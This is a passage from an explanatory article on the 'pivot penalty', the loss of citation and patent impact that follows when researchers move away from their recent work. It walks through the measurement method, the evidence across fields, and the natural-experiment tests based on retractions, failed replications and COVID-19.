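# The pivot penalty: what happens to researchers who change fields, and what it implies for scientists entering AI alignment

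## What is the pivot penalty and how is it measured?

The pivot penalty is the drop in impact that tends to accompany a change of research direction. The further researchers move from their recent work, the less other people use the new work. The penalty appears in both papers and patents, and the papers that move furthest receive on average less than half the citations usual for their field and year.

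The finding comes from *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which measured how far each paper was from its authors' recent papers and compared how often papers at different distances became highly cited. In this study, a pivot is a single paper or patent that draws on different literature from the researcher's recent work. A pivot can be small or large, depending on how different that literature is. Others use the word more loosely. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), for example, calls people pivoters if they apply for a doctorate in a discipline other than the one they studied before.

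### Citations and hit papers

Scientific papers list, or cite, the earlier works they rely on, and databases count how many later papers have cited each one. Citation counts are a crude measure of quality, because people also cite papers to attack them, out of habit, or because a reviewer asked. But they do reflect whether other researchers found a use for the work, and they exist for tens of millions of papers across all of science, which is true of hardly any other measure.

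Hill and colleagues compare each paper's citations only with those of papers from the same year and field, using a classification that splits research into 154 fields. Raw counts would be misleading because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and an ordinary paper in a field with many authors and long reference lists collects more than a good one in a small field where people cite sparingly. A paper in the top 5% by citations for its field and year is a hit paper, and the hit rate of any set of papers is the share that are hits. A whole field's hit rate in a given year is 5% by definition, so 8% is a good hit rate for a set of papers and 2% is a poor one.

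Counting only hits discards a lot of information, because a paper at the 90th percentile scores the same as one nobody ever cited, and many researchers never write a hit. Hill and colleagues give two reasons for using this measure. The first is that progress may depend on a small number of very important ideas. The second is that the theories favouring exploration of new areas mostly concern big successes, so a fair test should look for the benefit there. They also ran the analysis on average citations and on percentile ranks. They counted patent citations in the same way, comparing each patent with others from the same year and technology class.

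### What theory suggested beforehand

Long before anyone had measured pivots on this scale there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions.

Arguments for changing fields usually start from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), which divides an organisation's effort into exploration (searching, experimenting and taking risks) and exploitation (refining and using what it already knows how to do). The two compete for the same resources, and an organisation needs both. An organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and no particular competence, while one that only exploits gets stuck with a method that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one it never tried.

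March worried that organisations tend to drift towards exploitation. Exploring brings less certain and later benefits, whereas practice at a familiar activity brings quick ones, and each gain in skill makes that activity more attractive. An organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that it never takes up a superior one in which it has little experience. March noted that individuals and whole societies face the same problem. Applied to a scientist's career, his argument suggests that people stay in their niche too long, and that those who leave take a greater risk for a better chance of a major result. If so, high-pivot papers should include many failures but also a disproportionate number of hits.

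*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) gives an economic argument for staying in one field. Researchers must learn what is already known before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, this learning takes longer, and each new generation can respond by studying for more years or by specializing more narrowly. Narrow specialists then need each other's expertise. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do that.

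He tested the idea on American patents from 1975 onwards. Over the last quarter of the twentieth century, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at which people first patented rose by about 0.66 years per decade. He measured specialisation by how often an inventor's next patent was in a different technological area from the last. He included only people who invented alone, because a narrow specialist in a team can appear to switch areas when a colleague supplied the new expertise. He estimated that specialisation rose by about 6% per decade. The tendency to switch fell in 34 of 36 technology categories, though the fall was statistically significant in only 20. Solo inventors were also less likely to switch when their earlier patent built on a larger tree of previous patents, as one would expect if deep fields take longer to learn.

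In Jones's formal model an innovator chooses a specialty once and keeps it for life, so the model has no pivots in it and gives no direct prediction about them. The implication is fairly clear all the same. Somebody who changes fields has to make part of the climb again, against people who have already made it, and should do worse for a while. (Benjamin Jones is also one of the authors of the pivot study, so the burden of knowledge is not a theory that its authors came across afterwards.)

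March and Jones could both be right. Staying in a niche might be good for the researcher and bad for science as a whole, just as March observed that a choice can serve an organisation but be bad for the larger social system around it. But neither measured what happens to the impact of researchers' work when they change direction. Doing that requires a measure of how far they have moved.

### The formula

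Hill and colleagues infer what a paper is about from the journals it cites. A paper that leans on virology journals is drawing on virology, whatever department its authors sit in. For a given author, take all the papers from the past three years and count how many times they cite each journal. This gives a long list of numbers, one per journal, which mathematicians call a vector. Make the same kind of list for the new paper. Then:

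**pivot size = 1 − cosine(past, new) = 1 − (past · new) / (|past| × |new|)**

The term *past · new* is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. Journals that appear on only one list contribute nothing, because one of their counts is zero. The terms |past| and |new| are the lengths of the vectors, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Dividing by them keeps a long reference list from looking more similar merely because it is long. The result, the cosine, is 1 if the two lists cite the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the pivot size, which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for entirely different journals.

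Suppose an author's papers of the past three years cite journal A 30 times and journal B 10 times. The new paper cites A five times, B five times and a new journal, C, ten times. The products add up to 30 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 200. The length of the past vector is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, and that of the new one is the square root of 150, about 12.2. The cosine is 200 / (31.6 × 12.2), or about 0.52, so the pivot size is about 0.48. Some other papers the same author might write:

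| Citations to A | Citations to B | Citations to C | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 2 | 18 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The paper in the middle row cites only journal B, which the author had already cited in earlier work. It still scores 0.68 because B was a minor part of that work. A researcher can therefore make a sizeable pivot by focusing on what was previously a side topic, and a pivot size of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of the sources are new.

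Because the formula counts only an author's previous three years of work as recent, someone who returns to the subject of a doctorate finished fifteen years ago counts as pivoting. When Hill and colleagues used an author's entire past record instead, the spread of pivot sizes looked similar. Coauthored papers count in full towards the record of every author, including one who only ran the statistics.

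In the basic analyses, the pivot size of a paper with several authors is the average of their individual pivot sizes. If four specialists at 0.2 write a paper with a newcomer at 0.9, the paper scores 0.34, which looks like a small pivot even though it was a large one for the newcomer. The analyses that follow individual careers use each author's own pivot size.

The analysis includes only papers with at least five references, because shorter reference lists give the method little to work with and often belong to editorials or commentaries. Each author must also have at least five works, so that there is a record to compare with. Applying these rules to Dimensions, a very large commercial database of publications, leaves 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020.

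The database might merge two people with the same name, which would look like one researcher making a large pivot. To test for this, Hill and colleagues picked ten authors with a pivot above 0.95 in 2020, half of them with very common names, and checked 158 of their papers by hand against CVs and public profiles. All ten high-pivot papers belonged to the right person, as did at least 96% of the 158.

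*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, a 2022 study, also uses a cosine to track changes in researchers' interests, but calculates it from the subject matter of their own publications rather than from journals.

### The version for patents

Patents do not appear in journals, so Hill and colleagues use technology codes instead. Patent offices classify every invention in a hierarchy of these codes. For example, B29C45/64 sits inside B29C45 (injection moulding), which sits inside B29C, then B29, then the broad section B. The hierarchy has nine sections at the top and 210,347 subgroups at the bottom. For each inventor, the method compares the codes of the patents cited in a new patent with the codes of those the inventor cited over the previous three years, using the same formula as for papers.

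Each patent must again have at least five references, and each inventor at least five patents. The sample also excludes continuations, which are follow-up filings on an earlier application and would count as tiny pivots simply because they cover the same invention. This leaves about 1.8 million US patents from 1980 to 2015.

Inventors' pivot scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, near 0 and near 1. This is partly an artefact of thin records, because an inventor with one previous patent and a handful of references will almost always get a high score. But the two clusters remain when the sample includes only inventors with at least ten patents in the past three years. Hill and colleagues suggest that companies cause this pattern, because managers tell research groups either to continue their existing work or to switch to something else. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right,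 many inventors who pivot did not choose to.

### What counts as a large pivot

Three 2020 papers on COVID-19 illustrate the scale. One author, who had isolated and described bat viruses and worked on the MERS coronavirus in camels, had a pivot size of 0.18 for a paper on a method for isolating the new virus. Another, who had worked on vaccines and immune responses for HIV and influenza, had a pivot size of 0.51 for a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine candidate. The third, who had studied the statistics of urban crime, had a pivot size of 0.95 for a paper on the difficulty of forecasting the epidemic. Hill and colleagues describe the third case as a jump from unrelated topics, but one of the author's earlier papers dealt with viral processes on networks and another with fitting models to data as they arrive, which sounds like decent preparation for epidemic forecasting. The formula measures only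 the change of literature, so it does not account for methods carried over from earlier work.

Middling and large pivots are common. Among papers from 2020 that had nothing to do with COVID-19, the median pivot size was 0.60, so half of them moved clearly further than the mixed paper in the worked example. A high score does not necessarily mean a large change of subject, because the database distinguishes 40,225 journals and two papers on the same subject can easily cite different ones. When Hill and colleagues replaced journals with the 154 fields, only about 5% of papers scored above 0.5. Because the score depends on how fine the categories are, it is safer to use pivot size to rank papers by how far they moved than to read it as a percentage.

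Hill and colleagues also checked whether researchers had changed fields, using the broadest classification in the database, which has 22 fields. When a researcher's new paper falls in a field that is new to them, its pivot size averages about 0.7, against about 0.5 otherwise. The gap is modest partly because researchers move around a lot within these broad fields, and perhaps also because databases often assign papers to the wrong field. In computer science, the journal measure can make researchers appear to have moved when they haven't, because each year's conference proceedings enter the database as a new journal.

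## How large is the penalty and how widely does it hold?

Hill and colleagues ranked 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 by pivot size, or how far each paper moved from its authors' recent work, and divided them into 20 equal groups. Stopping in 2015 gave every paper at least about five years to collect citations. In the group with the smallest pivots, 7.4% of papers were hits, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest pivots and 5% on average.

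The rest of the distribution shifts too. Papers with the smallest pivots receive about 30% more citations than the mean for their field and year, while those with the largest receive about 55% fewer. Percentile ranks, which are less sensitive to a few very highly cited papers, show the same decline, from an average of the 58th percentile for the smallest pivots to the 36th for the largest. A typical high-pivot paper therefore still outranks about a third of its field.

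The penalty looks much the same whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, so it probably doesn't arise simply because people take longer to notice unfamiliar work.

### The very top

March's argument about exploration suggested that large pivots would produce more failures and more great successes. The prediction about failures holds. Hill and colleagues compared the 10% of papers with the largest pivots to the 10% with the smallest, and found that the large pivots were almost twice as common among the least cited papers in each field.

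Across thresholds from the top 10% to the top 0.1% of papers by citations, small pivots are roughly three to seven times as likely as large ones to qualify. The gap grows as the threshold gets stricter. This is evidence against the view that large pivots usually do worse but have a better chance of exceptional success. Similarly, *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* finds no sign that doctoral students from another discipline are more likely to achieve exceptional citation impact.

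Some large pivots still produce major work. At a rate of 2.2%, a group of more than a million papers includes tens of thousands of hits.

### The same researcher's other papers

The figures so far combine the effect of changing fields with differences between the researchers who change fields and those who don't. Researchers who range widely might have less funding, weaker training, or fewer citations whatever they work on. A within-researcher comparison, which measures each paper against the same author's other papers, removes such differences as long as they stay constant over time.

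On this comparison, the smallest pivots have a hit rate about 2.1 percentage points higher than the author's other work, and the largest about 1.8 points lower. That gap of 3.9 points is large when the average hit rate is 5%, though it is smaller than the raw gap of 5.2 points. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) reported these percentage-point differences as "2.1% more likely" and "1.8% less likely", which makes them sound trivial.

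The regressions in the study's supplement give an idea of how much of the raw pattern comes from differences between people. Each fits a straight line to the relationship between pivot size and hit rate:

| Papers | Fall in hit rate from pivot size 0 to 1, all papers compared | Same, within each researcher's own papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2010, authors with several papers in the same field and journal | 7.5 points | 4.1 points |
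| 2010 | 7.8 points | 5.3 points |

Comparing each researcher's papers only with one another removes between a third and almost half of the raw slope, because people who make large pivots generally write fewer hits even when they stay in their field. More than half of the slope remains, and the true share may be a little higher. Pivot size is a noisy measure, and comparing papers by the same person discards much of the real variation but keeps the noise, which tends to flatten the slope.

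### Papers that never reach a journal

A database of published papers leaves out work that nobody would publish. If large pivots are more likely to go unpublished, the figures above understate the penalty.

Hill and colleagues checked which of 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before or without journal publication) from 2015 to 2018 later appeared as published articles. Virtually all the preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were, a drop of 35%.

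The chance that a piece of work becomes a hit is the chance that it is published multiplied by the chance that a published paper is a hit. For the largest pivots, this is 0.65 × 2.2%, or about 1.4%. For the smallest, it stays close to 7.4%. Including unpublished work therefore raises the ratio of the smallest pivots' hit rate to the largest pivots' from a little over three to about five.

In their supplement, Hill and colleagues describe the combined hit rate for the largest pivots as "approximately two-thirds lower" than the rate for published papers. This appears to be a slip. If two-thirds of the papers are published, the rate falls by about one third. A fall of two-thirds would put it near 0.7%.

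The 1.4% figure is rough. It multiplies a publication rate for recent preprints by a hit rate for papers going back to 1970, and posting preprints was normal in some fields and unusual in others. It also counts every unpublished preprint as a miss, which is too strict for fields where people read and cite preprints directly. But neither rate includes projects that researchers abandoned before writing anything up, and these may be more common after a large pivot.

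### Patents and practical use

The penalty also appears in measures that depend less on academics' citing habits. This matters because academic citations could fall for reasons that have little to do with how useful the work is. For example, the people who write reference lists might not know of an outsider.

Inventors show the same pattern as scientists. The hit rate for patents falls from 8.0% for the smallest pivots to 3.8% for the largest. The gap appears at every level of detail in the technology codes used to measure pivots, and is widest with the most detailed codes and narrowest with the broadest.

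Hill and colleagues also compared the financial value of patents. Economists have estimated what investors think a patent is worth from how much a publicly traded company's share price moves on the day the patent is granted. These estimates exist for 802,000 of the patents, and by this measure those with the largest pivots are worth about 29% less than those with the smallest. Investors' guesses on the day are not the same as eventual profit, and the estimates leave out universities, start-ups and private inventors.

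A third check is whether the penalty extends to the use of science in technology. Patents are about 43% less likely to cite the scientific papers with the largest pivots. They also cite papers with very small pivots relatively rarely, mostly because of differences between fields. Patents cite nanotechnology far more often than astrophysics, and an astrophysicist who never leaves the subject will have small pivots and hardly any patent citations. When Hill and colleagues compared papers within fields, the dip in patent citations among the smallest pivots largely disappeared.

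### Across fields and over time

Hill and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of the 153 fields with at least 20 papers, because an average over all of science could hide fields where larger pivots go with higher impact. Impact falls as pivot size rises in 93.5% of these fields. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of papers, and even the largest of them are small computing fields where the journal-based measure works poorly. The penalty is also substantial in each of the broader groups they examined, including medicine, the physical sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. Among patents, impact falls with pivot size in 91.3% of 127 classes.

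These percentages count only the direction of the line, so a field with a tiny penalty counts the same as one with a severe penalty. They show that the pattern is widespread, but not how strong it is in each field.

The slope hardly changes when the analysis includes only papers with longer reference lists, so short lists do not explain the result either. Among papers from 2010, the hit rate falls by 6.9 points across the whole scale for those with at least five references, and by 7.0 points for those with at least 50. The penalty also remains when the comparison uses the 154 fields instead of journals.

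The penalty became steeper over time in 88.2% of scientific fields and 76.4% of patent classes. We would expect this from Jones's burden of knowledge, but it isn't proof, because other things changed over the same decades. For instance, the number of journals grew, so a pivot size of 0.7 may not mean quite the same in 1975 as in 2010. The patent results are somewhat reassuring, because the penalty steepens at all five levels of the technology hierarchy.

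### What does it cost to enter a new field?

Pivot size is an abstract quantity, and people usually think in terms of changing fields. Hill and colleagues offer a conversion, which puts the cost of entering a new field at about 40% of the chance of writing a hit. They get there in three steps:

1. Entering a new broad field goes with the rise in average pivot size already described, from about 0.5 to about 0.7.
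2. In recent years, papers at 0.7 have had a hit rate about 2 percentage points lower than papers at 0.5.
3. The average hit rate is 5%, and 2 is 40% of 5.

The 40% figure is a drop read off the general curve, not a comparison of hit rates between people who switched and people who stayed, and it is sensitive to how one reads the curve. The straight line for 2010 papers falls by 6.9 points over the whole scale, or only 1.4 points for a step of 0.2, which is 27% of the average hit rate. The within-researcher line for the same year gives a drop of about 1.1 points, or 21%. The curve may be steeper between 0.5 and 0.7 than overall, which would explain why the published figure is higher.

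On the other hand, the conversion may understate the penalty, because databases put some papers in the wrong field, which lowers the average pivot size of apparent field changes. A loss of between a fifth and two-fifths seems a fair estimate for an average change of broad field. A researcher whose new work shares almost no literature with their old work would have a pivot size well above 0.7 and should expect a larger loss.

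### Studies that count switching differently

Other researchers have measured changes of topic with different data and different definitions, and their results do not all agree.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. It built a network of each physicist's papers, linking any two that shared a reference, and treated the clusters in that network as topics. It counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers belonged to different clusters. The 10% of physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than the rest at every stage of their careers.

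This result fits the pivot penalty, but it is weaker evidence than the within-researcher comparison because it compares different people. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switchers attract fewer citations because they look less like leaders in any one area. The reason could equally be that people who find a productive topic early have no reason to leave it. Zeng and colleagues also found that physicists now switch more often than earlier generations did, so switching and its penalty may have grown together.

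*Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) used data from the same society's journals and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It took 14,726 physicists with at least 16 papers and compared the subjects of each person's first eight papers with those of their last eight, using the subject codes that physics journals assign. It measured the change with the same formula as pivot size, but with 67 branches of physics in place of journals. The more a physicist's subject had changed, the more likely their later papers were to receive more citations than their early ones. The pattern also held between adjacent sets of eight papers, and after an adjustment for how heavily people cite one another in each field. The change in subject was not linked to how fast people published, once the analysis accounted for how many papers they had published.

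Part of the disagreement comes from what each method counts as a change. Yu and colleagues illustrate how their measure differs from Zeng's with two imaginary scientists, each with 16 papers on two topics, A and B. The table adds the pivot sizes, on the assumption that the two topics cite entirely separate journals:

| Career | Pivot size | Switches between consecutive papers | Change from first eight papers to last eight |
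|---|---|---|---|
| Eight papers on A, then eight on B | 1 for the ninth paper, then falling to 0 | 1 out of 15 | 1 |
| A and B in turn throughout | About 0.3 for most papers | 15 out of 15 | 0 |

In the first career, any pivot penalty falls on the ninth paper and the few that follow. Once three years have passed without a paper on A, further papers on B no longer count as pivots under the formula. The later papers as a group could easily be better than the early ones, even if the move did harm at the time. Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the pivot study, told Physics World that changing direction is a disadvantage "at least initially". The pivot penalty measures the effect of moving, not how well someone does after ten years in the new field.

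Researchers can also reach a distant field through a series of small pivots, each of which would carry only a small penalty. Yu and colleagues found that the physicists whose subjects changed most over their careers were also those whose subjects changed most between adjacent sets of papers, and they infer that large changes mostly happen gradually.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from who is in the sample. The Yu study counted only physicists who published enough papers after the move, so it misses people who tried a new subject and failed, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The data also come only from physics journals, so they miss physicists who left for biology. And people whose early work attracted little attention have more reason to change subject and more room to improve. The study is therefore poor evidence that moving raises a scientist's impact, though it suggests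 that those who establish themselves in a new subject are not permanently worse off.

Machine learning is a harder case for the pivot penalty. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. After the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, in late 2012, much of the field turned from older statistical methods to deep learning. Bao and colleagues scored how similar each researcher's new titles and abstracts were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, and tracked the results until 2022. Like Hill and colleagues, they compared each researcher with themselves, and they also controlled for the number and standing of coauthors.

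Before 2013, similarity to a researcher's earlier work had no clear relationship with citations. From 2013 on, greater similarity was associated with lower citation impact. Work that was 10 points more similar to the researcher's earlier work ranked about 2 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference in the same year. This effect is modest, but it is opposite to the pivot penalty.

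Some of the difference comes from how impact was measured. The impact figures cover only papers accepted by these two selective conferences, so papers rejected after a move don't lower anyone's score. Failed moves may show up in output instead, because researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers at these conferences. This is consistent with the preprint's finding that large pivots were harder to publish. The moves were also fairly small by the standards of the pivot study. Someone who switched from an older method to neural networks was still a machine learning researcher, presenting to the same audience and citing many of the same conferences.

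But the result probably also reflects what happened in the field during those years. The value of staying put depends on how the field changes, and here a body of expertise lost much of its value within a few years. Researchers who kept to the older methods made small pivots, yet ended up further from their colleagues' work. Bao and colleagues limit their claim to rapid upheavals of this kind.

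## Does changing direction cause the drop in impact?

Researchers may choose to change direction at times when their work would have had less impact anyway. For example, a chemist whose grant has run out, or whose experiments have stopped producing anything new, has more reason than usual to try another subject.

Papers far from a researcher's earlier work may also be minor ones. An economist might help a friend at a hospital analyse a survey, or a physicist might spend a summer writing about traffic jams. Such papers get few citations because little effort went into them, and a researcher who worked seriously on the same subject might do much better.

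If researchers tend to pivot after bad years, or mostly in side projects, there would be a pivot penalty even if moving did no harm. A correlation that arose this way wouldn't help someone deciding whether to move predict how the move would affect their own impact.

Selection can also make the observed penalty smaller than the loss an average researcher would suffer if forced to move. People are more likely to take up a distant subject if they have a promising idea for it or know somebody there who wants to work with them, and those who would do worst probably stay where they are.

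### Bad years and side projects

The within-researcher comparison removes fixed differences between people, but not things that change from year to year or from paper to paper.

A within-researcher comparison can account for bad years, though, if it uses only papers from a single year. One regression by Hill and colleagues does this for 2010, comparing only papers that the same person published that year. The hit rate falls by 5.3 percentage points as pivot size goes from 0 to 1. A lost grant or an illness ought to affect all of a person's papers from that year, whatever their topic, yet about two-thirds of the raw slope remains.

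Comparing papers that a researcher published in the same year doesn't fully rule out a bad period as the cause of the gap, because the work may have been done at different times. A bad period may also affect only one line of research. But if researchers leave a subject because it no longer yields good results, their last papers on it should be weak, which should make their new work look better by comparison. Bad periods probably explain little of the gap between a researcher's papers in the old and new areas.

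Side projects are harder to rule out as an explanation, because publication databases don't record how long a paper took. The penalty is just as steep among papers with at least 50 references, and few people write those as side projects, though many of them are reviews. The patent results are slightly stronger evidence against this explanation. Filing a patent costs money, and if Hill and colleagues are right that managers often assign inventors to new areas, side projects can't explain most of the penalty among inventors. However, managers might reassign people whose last product failed.

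Some side projects make the penalty look smaller. When a statistician joins a team of cancer specialists, the paper may do very well because of the specialists, but the analyses of individual careers count it as a successful large pivot by the statistician.

The ideal test would be to assign researchers to new subjects at random and measure how their impact changed. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which an outside event pushes some researchers to change subjects but not other, similar researchers.

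### Researchers who had cited a retracted paper

Journals retract papers that turn out to be unreliable, whether through error or fraud. A retraction gives researchers who were building on the paper a reason to change direction that has nothing to do with their own ability.

Hill and colleagues took 13,455 papers retracted from 1975 to 2020 and identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before the year of its retraction. They excluded anyone who had written one of the retracted papers, since the retraction might harm that person's career directly. They compared this group with 162,793 researchers who had published about as much and at about the same rate, and who had cited other papers from the same journal and year but not the retracted ones.

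They then looked at how each group's papers changed after the retraction. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the affected group's change, a method called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that both groups share. Suppose the hit rate fell from 6% to 5.5% in the affected group and from 6% to 5.9% in the comparison group. The estimated effect of the retraction would be a fall of 0.4 percentage points (0.5 minus 0.1). The regressions also compare each person's later papers with that person's own earlier ones.

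After a retraction, the affected researchers' average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, and so presumably relied on it more, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

These changes are small, but they are averages that include many people who had cited the paper in passing and had no reason to change their plans. A rise of 0.025 could mean that one paper in ten moved by an extra 0.25 and the rest didn't move at all.

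More than half of that rise comes from a decline in the comparison group's pivots. After adjusting for general trends over time, that group's pivots shrank by 0.017 after the retraction date, while the affected researchers' pivots grew by only 0.008. So retractions seem to have prevented a decline in pivot size at least as much as they caused an increase. The repeat citers did clearly change direction, as their pivots grew by 0.025 while those of their comparison group shrank by 0.012.

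The results are statistically significant, but probably less precise than they look. Hill and colleagues calculated the margins of error as if each researcher were a separate case. But each retraction affected about twelve researchers on average, and they often worked on related subjects, so anything else that happened in those subjects at the time would have affected them together.

### Why the implied penalty is too large

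The retraction study measures what happens after a retraction. To estimate the effect of the pivot itself, one divides the change in impact by the change in pivot size:

**effect of a full pivot on hit rate = −0.004 / 0.025 = −0.16**

Hill and colleagues used two-stage least squares, which is based on this idea. It uses only the pivoting that the retractions caused and leaves out pivots that people made for their own reasons. The table gives their results for three measures of impact. The implied figures differ slightly from what you get by dividing the rounded numbers.

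| Measure of impact | Fall after retraction, cited at least once | Implied fall from pivot size 0 to 1 | Fall after retraction, cited at least twice | Implied fall from pivot size 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.4 points | 16.4 points | 0.7 points | 19.1 points |
| Hit rate, first two years of citations only | 0.7 points | 26.6 points | 1.1 points | 30.8 points |
| Citations as a multiple of the field average | 0.041 | 1.64 | 0.061 | 1.67 |

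An effect of 16 points is at least twice the slope among all papers (7 to 8 points) and three or four times the slope within researchers (4 to 5). It can't hold across the whole scale, because the smallest pivots have a hit rate of 7.4%, and a fall of 16 points would put the largest pivots below zero. The citation figures have the same problem. Papers with the smallest pivots get about 1.3 times the field average, so a fall of 1.64 would give the largest pivots a negative number of citations.

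The calculation works only if retractions lower impact solely by making researchers change direction, and retractions could easily lower it in other ways. Readers may avoid all work related to a discredited result, and researchers may lose a year repeating experiments that relied on it. Either effect would also lower the impact of researchers who didn't change direction.

Even slight harm of this kind distorts the estimate, because dividing by 0.025 multiplies the harm by 40. If a retraction directly lowered the hit rate by a tenth of a percentage point, that would add 4 points to the implied penalty, about as much as the whole within-researcher slope. A direct loss of 0.4 points would account for the full result even if changing direction were harmless.

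Hill and colleagues consider a version of this problem and argue that it would make a decline harder to detect. If a retraction discredits a whole area, people also stop citing the affected researchers' older papers in that area, which lowers the "before" figure. The team therefore repeated the analysis counting only the citations each paper received in its first two years, because most older papers had passed that point before the retraction. The estimated fall in the hit rate grew from 0.4 to 0.7 points.

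But the larger figure isn't necessarily the better one. Counting only citations from a paper's first two years keeps the retraction from affecting the older papers' counts, but a newer paper's first two years all come after it. If readers avoid the area, new papers there would lose citations throughout those two years, and the estimated fall would grow even without a pivot penalty. Looking separately at the affected researchers who stayed in the area would help. If their hit rate fell just as much, moving could hardly be the cause.

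The repeat citers' larger losses don't establish whether pivoting does harm either. These researchers pivoted more, which could explain the losses, but more of their work also relied on the retracted paper, so any direct damage from the retraction would have been greater too.

The retraction estimate might also exceed the ordinary slope for more benign reasons. Noise in the pivot measure flattens an ordinary slope but not one from a natural experiment like this. To explain the whole gap, though, noise would have to make up about two-thirds of the variation in pivot size among a researcher's own papers. Forced moves may also go worse than chosen ones. A researcher who leaves because a retraction has undermined their line of work may have no idea where to go next, whereas most people who pivot by choice have at least a project in mind. If so, the estimate is a poor guide to what voluntary movers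 should expect.

### Failed replications in psychology

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. In 64 cases it couldn't reproduce the original finding. Hill and colleagues used the results as a second, much smaller natural experiment. The affected group was 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the 64 papers but hadn't written any of them. The comparison group had cited other 2008 papers from the same journals.

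This design has an advantage over the retraction design because the choice of which papers to test was close to random. After the replication results came out, the affected researchers' pivot size rose by 0.014 relative to the comparison group and their hit rate fell by 1.5 points.

The estimated effect is again negative, but it is much larger than the within-researcher estimate. At the within-researcher slope of 5.3 points over the full scale, a pivot of 0.014 should lower the hit rate by about 0.07 points, but the actual fall was about twenty times that. The two-stage estimate is that a full pivot lowers the hit rate by 112 percentage points, which is impossible, since a probability can't fall by more than 100. The margin of error includes zero.

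Some of this is probably chance, because 843 people who relied on at most 64 papers is a small sample. But we would also expect it if the failed replications directly damaged the affected researchers' work. A psychologist whose whole approach had come into doubt could lose readers without changing subject. The comparison group doesn't remove this problem, because it leaves out people who had cited the 36 papers that replicated. Those people would have been a useful check, because the work they relied on was also tested and passed.

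### COVID-19

Unlike a retraction, which pushes researchers out of a subject, the COVID-19 pandemic drew them into one. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2022), the working paper that preceded the *Nature* article, found 95,511 papers from 2020 that mentioned the virus or the disease in their titles or abstracts. The first appeared in January, and by May the subject made up 4.5% of all new scientific papers. The papers came from every broad field, including economics, education and law.

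The COVID-19 papers were unusually large pivots. Their median pivot size was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year, and their average was higher in all 154 fields. Hill and colleagues took 6,406 scientists who first published in 2005 and wrote about COVID-19 in 2020, and paired each with a scientist of the same field, starting year and publication rate who didn't write about it. The pivot sizes of the COVID-19 group had been broadly stable for years and then jumped, but only for their COVID-19 papers, so these weren't simply people who change subject all the time.

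In 83% of fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 had a stronger average citation record than those who didn't. This counts against the idea that large pivots have less impact only because struggling researchers make them.

Papers from 2020 had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues scored each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. This score reflects editors' judgment of a paper rather than its use by readers, but the papers' own early citations showed a similar pattern.

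By this measure, COVID-19 papers did much better than other papers of the same pivot size. Among COVID-19 papers, though, those with the largest pivots had a hit rate 61% lower than those with the smallest, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025). Because most COVID-19 papers were large pivots, the pivot penalty cancelled most of the topic's advantage. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in weaker journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with pivots at or below the median. Hill and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared papers by the same researcher.

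The pandemic gave researchers a clear outside reason to change direction, but it doesn't explain why some had to move further than others. Those who already worked on coronaviruses had samples, equipment and colleagues in place in January 2020. Those from distant fields had to start quickly from nothing, and some of their papers were surely lockdown side projects. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't treat the pandemic as a natural experiment, as they do the retractions, because it affected all of science at once and left no comparison group.

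The decline is also less consistent across fields than in the overall curve. Among non-COVID papers from 2020, impact fell as pivot size increased in 89.5% of fields. Among COVID-19 papers, it fell in only 66 of 111 fields (59.5%), not far from the 50% expected by chance.

Part of this is noise, because a field needed only 20 papers to enter the count. In fields far from medicine, nearly everyone who wrote about COVID-19 was making a large pivot, so pivot size varied little. But the weak result also suggests that some of the 61% reflects differences between fields. Infectious disease researchers made small pivots and got into leading medical journals, while education researchers made large pivots and did not. These differences can't explain the whole penalty, because it also appears among papers by the same person. But they make the pandemic weaker evidence of a universal pivot penalty than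 the overall curve suggests.

### What the measure can and cannot show

Both natural experiments use pivot size to measure how far researchers moved, and the journal-based version of this measure has weaknesses that could affect the slope.

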